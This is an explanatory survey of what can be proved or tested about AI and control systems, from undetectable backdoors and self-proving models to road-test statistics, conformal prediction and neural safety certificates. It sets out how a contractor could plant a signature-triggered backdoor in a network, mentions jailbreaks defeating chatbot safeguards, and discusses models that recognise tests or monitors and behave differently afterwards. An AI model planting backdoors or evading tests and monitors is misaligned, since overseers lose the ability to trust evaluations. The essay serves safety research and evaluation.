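In *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of AI Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo, Soma and Castro accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations that have already been proved aligned, and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps.

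This answers the claim that Rice's theorem makes guarantees impossible, but it leaves largely open which systems developers could guarantee. A program that stops immediately without doing anything meets almost any safety standard, and Melo and colleagues don't show that the provable systems include anything as capable as current models. A system can also do a lot of harm before it stops, so requiring it to stop isn't enough without the rest of the standard.

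### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography provides a more specific impossibility result. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest contractor could add a backdoor, so that a small, secret change to any application gets it approved. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

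One of their constructions works for any network, if the bank can run it but not inspect its weights. The contractor adds a component that searches the fine details of the application for a digital signature, which is a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find even one input on which the altered network behaves differently from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature. The construction therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

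Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of network, called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The contractor draws the "random" weights from a slightly different distribution that has a hidden direction. Telling the two distributions apart requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is hard because an efficient solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, which relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

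The result limits what any verifier can do with these networks. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could certify from a network's weights alone that no small change to an application alters the decision. It could never certify a backdoored network, because some small change does alter that network's decision. If it certified honest networks reasonably often, people could use it to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. So it must nearly always fail to certify honest networks too.

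The evidence that continuous learning with errors is hard comes from general lattices, so an attack that works only on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry, wouldn't break the construction. An attack on general lattices would remove the main reason to trust it. The constructions based on signatures and on sparse principal component analysis don't depend on lattices.

However, the theorem concerns people who receive a finished network from someone they don't trust. It doesn't imply that ordinary training produces hidden backdoors. In the random-features construction, all the tampering is in the random numbers, so the bank could supply those itself and repeat the training to check the result.

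The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on a similar idea in its plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. If someone hid a network's workings this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The essay says ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this.

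### A proof with every answer

Developers can avoid many of these problems by checking each answer instead of proving properties of the network. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a network to give a proof along with its answer. A small, fixed program called the verifier then accepts or rejects the proof. For every input, the verifier has at most a very small chance of accepting a wrong answer, whatever network produced it, even one with an undetectable backdoor.

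The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 84 and 30 and the network answers 6. The verifier can check this answer without examining how the network found it. It checks that 6 divides both numbers. The network also supplies two multipliers, −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of this equation, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6.

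A network with about six million parameters learned to give the right answer almost every time, but after training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved its answer only about 60% of the time. When the examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, this rose to more than 95%. A lower rate makes the network less useful but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier rejects any answer that comes without a valid proof.

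The method works well when proofs are easy to check and rejecting an answer does no harm. For example, a programming assistant can try again if the verifier rejects its code. But a car approaching an obstacle can't wait for a better answer, so it needs a safe fallback.

The method also needs a precise definition of a correct answer. Arithmetic has one, but whether a braking command is correct depends on the road, so a verifier would need an explicit model of the road to check a proof that the command is correct.

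## What can testing guarantee about a system nobody has modelled?

The 299 road tests of the braking car put an upper limit on how often it would fail to stop in time, without any model of the car or the road. The same method works for any system that engineers can test in the conditions where people will use it, but a lower permitted failure rate requires more tests.

### Three million clean runs

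Suppose each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is ε or more, this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). To claim with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ε, engineers need this probability to be no more than δ, so they need about

n = ln(1/δ)/ε

trials without a single failure. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 trials, and ruling out one in a million takes three million. Randomised smoothing rests on the same kind of count, applied to noisy copies of one image.

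The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not how likely it is that a particular system meets the standard. A system with a failure rate above one in a million would pass at most 5% of the time. If a company tests a hundred such systems and sells the ones that pass, it could sell about five of them, each with an apparently valid test result.

A test that allows one failure needs more trials, about 4.7 million, to support the same claim. If the engineers repair the fault instead, they have a new system, and strictly speaking they have to start counting again from zero.

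### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

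Even good cars will probably be involved in some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. The estimate requires data on about 96 deaths and therefore about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years. They concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving before release, at least where deaths are concerned.

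By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash that killed a motorcyclist, who hit a Waymo from behind as it was entering a car park and was thrown in front of another car. Even if that were the only death, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. These counts include deaths regardless of who was at fault. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

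For more common events, the record is much more informative. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The top row corresponds to three crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes occur independently, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. This guarantee about an outcome property did not require a model of San Francisco.

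An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes to make the comparison, and they couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their mileage.

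The guarantee comes with conditions. The cities where Waymo operates have little snow, so the figures don't cover driving in it. They also pool every version of the software since the service began. Waymo's total rose by about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so a version that ran for one month without a death would have shown only that its death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, some 16 times the human rate. Getting a better figure requires assuming that the new version is no worse than the old ones, which the mileage can't establish.

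Most of this evidence also comes from carrying passengers, so it could not have justified letting the cars carry passengers in the first place.

### A million years of flight tests

Aircraft designers need far lower failure rates than these. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. On average, testers would wait over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

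Programmers normally fix the faults that tests reveal, so perhaps they could extrapolate a program's future reliability from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the required reliability only after its programmers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

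Faster testing can help if a system acts rarely. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But a flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Developers can run a simulator faster than real time, but the guarantee then applies to the simulated world, and a simulator is an explicit model that may be wrong.

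Combining components is another way to reach very low failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two object detectors fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities. If each fails one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million. About 3,000 tests of each detector without a failure would support that joint rate, giving 95% confidence for each detector separately that its failure rate is at most one in a thousand, and about 90% confidence that this holds for both.

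Butler and Finelli consider the independence assumption the weak point. Programmers who write separate versions of the same software may make the same mistakes, and fog can hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a laser scanner. To verify by testing that joint failures are as rare as one in a million, the developer again needs three million tests.

### Ranges that are usually right

Tests can also show how far off a system's predictions tend to be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, uses any predictor's past errors to set a margin around its new predictions, with a guaranteed error rate.

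Suppose a neural network predicts a car's stopping distance from a view of the road ahead. Engineers make 99 test stops that are not used in training. For each stop, they record the actual distance minus the predicted distance as a score. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, say 3 m. From then on, the car adds 3 m to every prediction.

The chance that the next stop takes longer than this is at most 5%. If the next stop comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the original scores only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. For n scores and an error rate α, the rule is to take the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

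The argument doesn't depend on the network or the physics of braking. A bad network will have large scores, so the margin will be wide. Control engineers also use conformal margins when calculating where a moving system can go, but those calculations require a model of the system.

However, the 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 stops the engineers might have made. An unlucky set gives a margin that is too small more than 5% of the time, and there is about a 5% chance of getting a set whose margin covers less than 91% of future stops.

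The guarantee also averages over roads. Suppose that four of the 99 test stops were on ice and had by far the largest errors. The 95th smallest error, which sets the margin, then comes from a dry road, and the margin may be too small on every icy road. The guarantee would still be correct, because it covers all stops taken together and not icy ones in particular. Engineers can calibrate separately for icy roads, but they need at least 19 icy test stops for a 5% error rate, and the car must be able to tell when the road is icy. Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual road without further assumptions.

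As before, guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of tests. With scores from n test stops, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 stops.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), Majumdar, Farid and Sonar bound how well a robot's learned policy for choosing actions will perform in environments it has never encountered. They assume that the training environments, such as rooms with different arrangements of obstacles, are a random sample from the same population as the new ones, but they don't need to know what that population is.

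Instead of a single policy, the method produces a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws one at random for each environment. The developer chooses a starting distribution before seeing the training environments, and training then shifts it towards policies that do well. The cost of a run is between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 for none. With N training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

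average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training shifted the distribution. A policy that has only memorised the training rooms will usually be very far from the starting distribution, so its bound will be poor.

For example, suppose the robot collides in 8% of 1,000 training rooms, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01. The square root is then about 0.097, so the robot will collide in at most 17.7% of new rooms. With 100,000 training rooms and everything else unchanged, the limit falls to about 9%. Majumdar and colleagues train the policy to minimise this limit.

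In simulation, they applied the method to avoiding obstacles and grasping objects. They also flew a Parrot Swing, a small commercial drone, through real obstacle courses. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) extended the method to policies that learn from human demonstrations, and tested it on a real robot arm that grasped mugs and pushed objects.

This is a guarantee on outcomes, and its proof uses only the costs of the training runs, not an explicit model of the environment. But robots usually do most of their training in a simulator, because they would otherwise crash thousands of times. The formula then bounds the cost only in new simulated rooms. Extending the bound to real rooms requires a separate argument, for which the hardware trials provide some evidence but no proof.

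A developer with plenty of environments may not need PAC-Bayes. If a finished policy has no collisions in 1,000 fresh rooms, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.46% on its collision rate, with 99% confidence. For a policy with no collisions in its 1,000 training rooms and the same KL of 10, a tighter version of the PAC-Bayes bound gives about 1.9%. PAC-Bayes is useful when environments are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

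### Certificates for language models

The BEAVER verifier can bound the chance of a forbidden response to one exact prompt by exploring the most likely responses. Researchers can cover many prompts by sampling them at random and applying the same statistics as for cars.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues used random sampling to estimate how often a language model gives biased answers. They built sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and began each prompt with text that might provoke bias. They drew this text at random from a defined population, such as random tokens or variations on known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). From the share of sampled sets with unbiased answers, they calculated a range that contains the true share with high confidence. If none of 50 samples produces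 biased answers, for instance, a standard two-sided 95% interval still allows a true rate of bias of up to about 7%.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to whole conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* They linked related questions in a network and generated conversations by moving through it at random. For the worst model, they certified that at least 70% of the conversations in one population generated this way would produce a catastrophic response, such as dangerous instructions.

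Proving a high lower limit like this takes few samples, so the method is good at proving that a model is unsafe, but a useful proof of safety needs far more. If a service answers a billion prompts a week, three million tests without a bad answer only show that it gives fewer than about 1,000 bad answers a week. A person or a reliable program also has to judge all three million responses.

Learning theorists have tried to derive guarantees from the training data instead. For large networks, the classical bounds were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error rate of 100% or more. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained a better bound by heavily compressing a language model about the size of GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. Few models have a very short description, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a large amount of training text by luck. The size of the compressed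 model plays the same role in this bound as KL does in the bound for robots.

The bound guaranteed an average prediction error of at most about 12 bits per token, which is weak but better than the 15.6 bits from guessing uniformly. A later paper by Lotfi and colleagues obtained better-than-chance bounds for LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters by counting individual tokens, rather than documents, as data. These are impressive results about why learning works, but they aren't much use for safety. They bound the average error in predicting text, and a model can predict text very well on average while giving a few people instructions for making a weapon.

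A test normally records whether a prompt produced a harmful response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that a prompt will produce one, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts grows predictably with sample size.

Suppose the worst of 10 prompts has a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁶. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues extrapolate, each hundredfold increase in prompts would halve the exponent, so the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a chance of 10⁻³, and the worst of 10 million about 3%. A developer could therefore anticipate a problem even if no harmful response had appeared in testing.

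The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the test, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. But they are not guarantees, because they extrapolate from the trend among ordinary prompts. If a few prompts cause the behaviour through an entirely different mechanism, such as a backdoor with a secret trigger, they can't be predicted from that trend.

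### When deployment differs from the test

All of these guarantees assume that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the tests. If the mix differs, but no event's probability changes by more than η, then a failure rate of at most ε in the tests implies a rate of at most ε + η in use. For example, if 1% of real journeys are in snow, the tests included none, and everything else is the same, then η is 0.01. The three million runs without a failure that showed a failure rate below one in a million then show only that it is below about one in a hundred.

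Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million requires knowing the mix of future conditions to within about one part in a million, or having a reason to think that the differences between future and tested conditions don't matter. Tests in past conditions can't provide either.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) modified conformal prediction so that the margin grows after each error and shrinks slightly after each success. The long-run error rate then approaches its target, even if an opponent chooses the conditions. With a typical setting, the rate over 10,000 predictions is within about two percentage points of a 5% target. The theorem is unusually strong because it makes no assumption about the world. But the method is unacceptable where a single error can kill someone, because the system widens its margin only after it has made errors, and the theorem guarantees only their average frequency.

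Trials may also not be independent. Understanding AI describes an incident in Wuhan in April 2026, when robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over the city at about the same time, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. A fleet can drive many millions of miles without such an event and then have hundreds of failures in a few minutes. Testing for shared faults depends mainly on how long the fleet's common software has run, so adding more cars helps much less than the mileage suggests.

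Random testing can underestimate the risk from people who want a system to fail, because they don't pick inputs at random. If one prompt in a trillion defeats a chatbot's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it and then publish it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Chaudhary and colleagues' certificates do include some known jailbreaks, but only in the proportions the researchers chose. An attacker can also repeat a prompt. One that works on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

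Deploying a system can itself change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles from the early days would then no longer support the same conclusion about safety. They expect powerful AI to change its conditions much more, so they advise developers to assume that such changes will happen.

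A system that can detect tests could behave well in all of them and differently afterwards. Statistics from the tests would then bound only its behaviour in tests, however many there were. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests can't easily rule out this kind of deception, and language models do sometimes write that they may be in a test. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but a developer who wants to rely on the results has to show that it doesn't.

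### Arguments in place of guarantees

No AI laboratory can guarantee that its most capable models are safe in general use, so laboratories combine several kinds of weaker evidence. Some now try to organise that evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long expected such arguments from operators.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software, and checks that process afterwards against its crash statistics. Part of the evidence for the safety case comes from simulation. In a study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's researchers reconstructed each crash and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation helps make up for the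 shortage of data on real fatal crashes, but its results depend on an explicit model of how cars and drivers move.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning of the most capable models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. The company was still working on a framework at the time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out several layers of protection. Developers keep models in sandboxes during research, test their alignment and monitor them while staff use them, and add safeguards against misuse before public release.

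OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

Several layers are better than one, but it is hard to say how much better. If three layers each stop 99% of dangerous actions and fail independently, together they let through one in a million. But a model that can recognise a test might also be able to recognise a monitor, so a single ability could defeat several layers at once. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software applies with more force here, because an AI model, unlike a bug in flight software, might act to evade the backup.

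Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to contain numbers, such as a limit on how many times a year a system may cause harm of a given size. They accept evidence from both tests and theory, but they expect most of the improvement to come from theory, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the forces involved, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade.

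## How is a learned controller certified against a model of what it controls?

Developers sometimes train a controller for a machine that engineers can already model. They can then combine the trained network with the model and try to prove outcome properties of the closed loop. This is much harder than proving input-output properties of the network alone. The difference between the two kinds of property can be important, as it is for the networks made for the aircraft system ACAS Xu.

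### The aircraft networks in flight

Each Reluplex proof about these networks concerns a single output, but whether two aircraft collide depends on how they move in response to a series of outputs.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks keep aircraft apart. Once a second, the networks output an advisory, which is either "clear of conflict" or a turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. In their model of flight, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, its sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the other aircraft (the intruder) never turns. A near-collision occurs if the two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally at the same altitude.

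Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them, so a program can run the networks on every relevant grid point. The program starts from all possible near-collisions, divided into about 1.27 million groups, and works backwards one second at a time to find the states that lead to them. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 km), it has found a complete path to a near-collision.

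The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without the rounding showed that the original networks fail too. In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the networks immediately order a turn, but the slower aircraft can't get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the networks turn it back.

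Bak and Tran then limited their aircraft to speeds of 1,000–1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100–1,300 km/h). This time they got a proof, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but it covers only the version with rounding. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to the real system by adding the rounding to it, which usually reduces performance a little. At slightly lower speeds the proof failed, and Bak and Tran found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

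Random simulation would probably have missed that case. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near-collisions, none with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

The near-collisions found under the model's ideal conditions would also occur in a more realistic model that still allows an intruder to fly straight, which makes the failures more convincing. The proof is less convincing under these conditions because it assumes a straight-flying intruder and doesn't cover one that turns. The results concern an early prototype, so they don't show that later versions are unsafe.

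### Three kinds of certificate

Bak and Tran's program had to trace whole encounters. A certificate is a function of the state whose value can't change in the wrong direction, so a verifier only has to check single steps.

The certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which must decrease at every step. For the controller computed from two measurements, x² works because each step halves the deviation x, which quarters x².

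A barrier function proves that a system stays safe. Suppose a car is braking at 8 m/s², with speed v and distance d to an obstacle. Let B = v²/16 − d, which is the braking distance minus the distance left. While the car brakes, its braking distance and d both shrink by v metres per second, so B stays constant. If the car starts braking at 20 m/s with 30 m left, B is 25 − 30 = −5 and remains −5. In a collision, d would be zero and B would be zero or more, so the car can't hit the obstacle.

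Random disturbances can temporarily push any such function in the wrong direction, so for random systems the verifier checks only the function's average change. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Suppose that a function V of the state is a supermartingale, is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 100 in every unsafe state. Then the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state is at most 1%.

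To see why, think of V as the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games, starting with £1 and stopping on reaching £100. No strategy can raise the gambler's average wealth above £1. A chance of more than 1% of reaching £100 would do so, so the chance is at most 1%.

For example, suppose a robot is five steps from the edge of a cliff. Every second it moves one step, towards the edge with probability 1/4 and away with probability 3/4. When it is k steps from the edge, let V = 3⁵⁻ᵏ, so V is 1 at the start and 243 at the edge. A step towards the edge triples V and a step away divides it by three, so the expected next value is ¼ × 3V + ¾ × V/3 = V. The robot's chance of ever going over the edge is therefore at most 1/243, or about 0.4%.

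This guarantee covers goals with no deadline. No learner can have a PAC guarantee for such goals in every unknown environment, but that theorem does not apply here because the designer of the certificate knows the environment's probabilities.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, strengthened the conditions so that the certificate also covers reaching a target. Until the system reaches the target, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step. V can't be negative, so this can't continue forever. If V is at least 100 in unsafe states, the probability is at least 99% that the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously instead of in steps.

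### A network proposes and a verifier checks

For most systems, a certificate is harder to guess than in these examples, so researchers train a neural network to be one. Alessandro Abate and colleagues built tools that do this for systems without randomness, and Žikelić and colleagues adapted the idea to systems with randomness.

The method starts with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning. A program then trains a second network to satisfy the conditions on V at a sample of states. A verifier checks whether the conditions hold at every state. If it finds states where they fail, it adds those states to the training examples, and the program adjusts both networks before the verifier checks again. The training can use any shortcut, since the guarantee depends only on the final check.

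That check has to cover infinitely many states. The verifier calculates the expected change in V at the points of a grid, then covers the states in between with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast that expected change can vary. Suppose that V falls by 0.5 on average at some grid point, and the expected change varies by at most 10 per unit of distance. Then V falls on average everywhere within 0.05 of the point. The Lipschitz constant depends on how steeply the system's equations, the policy and the certificate can vary, so the program also trains the networks to avoid steep slopes.

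Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple system with two state variables, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. They could not certify policies with little initial training on any of the three systems when the policies were fixed. When the program could also change the policies, it certified success probabilities of 96.7% on the simple system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum.

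Higher probabilities are harder to certify because the certificate V has to be steeper. Proving a success probability of 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, which requires an extremely fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also found a fast way to calculate smaller Lipschitz constants.

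| System | State variables | Highest certified probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four test systems | 2 | 99.9999% | under 3 minutes |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
| Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |

The number of state variables is the main obstacle. A grid with 200 points per variable has 40,000 points for two variables, 1.6 billion for four and 64 trillion for six. Badings and colleagues refine the grid only where a condition narrowly fails, which helps, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

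Branch-and-bound can handle somewhat larger systems. The drone problems in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, are checks of this kind. The competition's best-known team trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and in each problem a verifier must check the function in the region where its value lies between two levels. A drone flying in a vertical plane has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the three corresponding speeds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster branch-and-bound checks on six systems, but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

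### Models learned from data

Every certificate so far requires the designer to know the equations of motion and the probabilities of any disturbances. If the model comes from data instead, the proof has to hold for every model that is plausible given the data.

Suppose nobody knows how often the robot by the cliff steps towards the edge, but it did so in 2,300 of 10,000 recorded steps. If the steps are independent and the probability of stepping towards the edge is always the same, that probability is below 25% with 99% confidence. The function V still works for any probability up to 25%, since a lower probability only makes V fall faster. The designer can therefore say with 99% confidence that the robot's chance of ever going over the edge is at most 0.4%.

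An interval Markov decision process applies the same idea to a whole table of transitions. Each entry is a range instead of a single probability, and a program calculates the chance of failure using the worst values in every range. Engineers first have to divide the states of a continuous system into finitely many cells. Žikelić and colleagues point out that, in methods that do this, approximation errors add up over time, so a longer period requires more cells.

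A Gaussian process can learn continuous dynamics. It predicts the next state with a margin of error, which is narrow near earlier measurements and wide far from them. With a chosen probability, the true dynamics are within these margins for all states and actions at once. This guarantee requires a known limit on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which roughly measures how sharply the function bends. The limit has the same role as linearity in the two-measurement controller, but it is a much weaker assumption. Measurements can't establish it either, because a function that is smooth at all the measured points may still jump between them.

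Conformal prediction avoids that assumption. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how a system moves, then used 1,000 fresh runs to set a margin around its predictions for each future step. They then checked whether the whole predicted path from each of 2,000 new starting states, including the margins, avoided the unsafe states.

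They tested the method in seven simulated settings, one with a 72-dimensional state. For balancing a pole on a cart, it gave a strong guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the five methods they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two of those methods did get long guarantees for a drone, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still, so a controller can be certified safe without doing anything useful.

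With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 83%, even if all 2,000 starting states pass. This is because the margins cover 90% of runs and the formula also allows for an unlucky sample of starting states.

Their theorem also assumes that the margins cover at least 90% of runs from every individual starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. A run can be unsafe only if it leaves the margins, which happens at most 10% of the time on average, or if its starting state would fail the check. The fairly simple fix is to add these two probabilities, which bounds the overall chance of an unsafe run. The result is almost the same when nearly all the starting states pass.

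### Learning without accidents

A controller that learns on a real machine has to be safe before it has much data. Vignola and colleagues call this problem "ill-posed" without prior knowledge. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, shows how much prior knowledge a proof of safety requires.

The designer supplies a rough initial model, perhaps from a simulator or old recordings, and a limit on how far the true dynamics can differ from it, measured by the RKHS norm. At least one policy must be safe, with some room to spare, for every system within a margin that this limit implies. The noise must be normally distributed. The machine works in episodes of fixed length, and someone has to reset it after each one.

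Vignola and colleagues draw many random systems from a Gaussian process and require the policy to be safe in all of them, because finding the worst plausible system and making the policy safe for it is usually intractable. With enough draws, at least one is probably very close to the true system, and the algorithm tightens the safety limit to allow for the remaining difference. After each episode, it uses the new data to correct the draws.

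The algorithm explores with the policy that has the highest predicted reward among those that are safe in every draw and would provide enough new information. It stops exploring when no safe policy would provide enough. Vignola and colleagues prove that it stops after finitely many episodes, and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable through a continuous series of safe policies. Some good policies are not reachable this way. A stunt car might be safe if it stops before a gap or jumps it at full speed, but no series of safe attempts at intermediate speeds connects the two.

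The number of draws needed for the proof can be enormous. The amount by which the algorithm tightens the limit is

ζ × √n × T² × C / σ,

where ζ is how close the best draw is to the true system, n is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps per episode, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the size of the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 200,000ζ. To tighten the limit by no more than 1, the closest draw must match the true system to within five millionths. Even if each draw had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being that close in any one variable, its chance for all four would be one in 100 million. Reaching 99% confidence would then take about 460 million draws.

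Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of draws can be large, and report that far fewer produce safe policies in practice. Those runs are evidence that the method works, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The guarantee also applies to average cost. With high probability, the expected total cost stays below the limit in every episode. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, a limit of 0.05 allows one episode in 20 to end in a crash. Vignola and colleagues leave guarantees for each state to future work.

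In simulation, the algorithm learned to swing up a pendulum and to swing up a pole on a cart without exceeding the cost limit in any episode. A version that ignored uncertainty, checking safety only in the average predicted system, exceeded the limit in both tasks.

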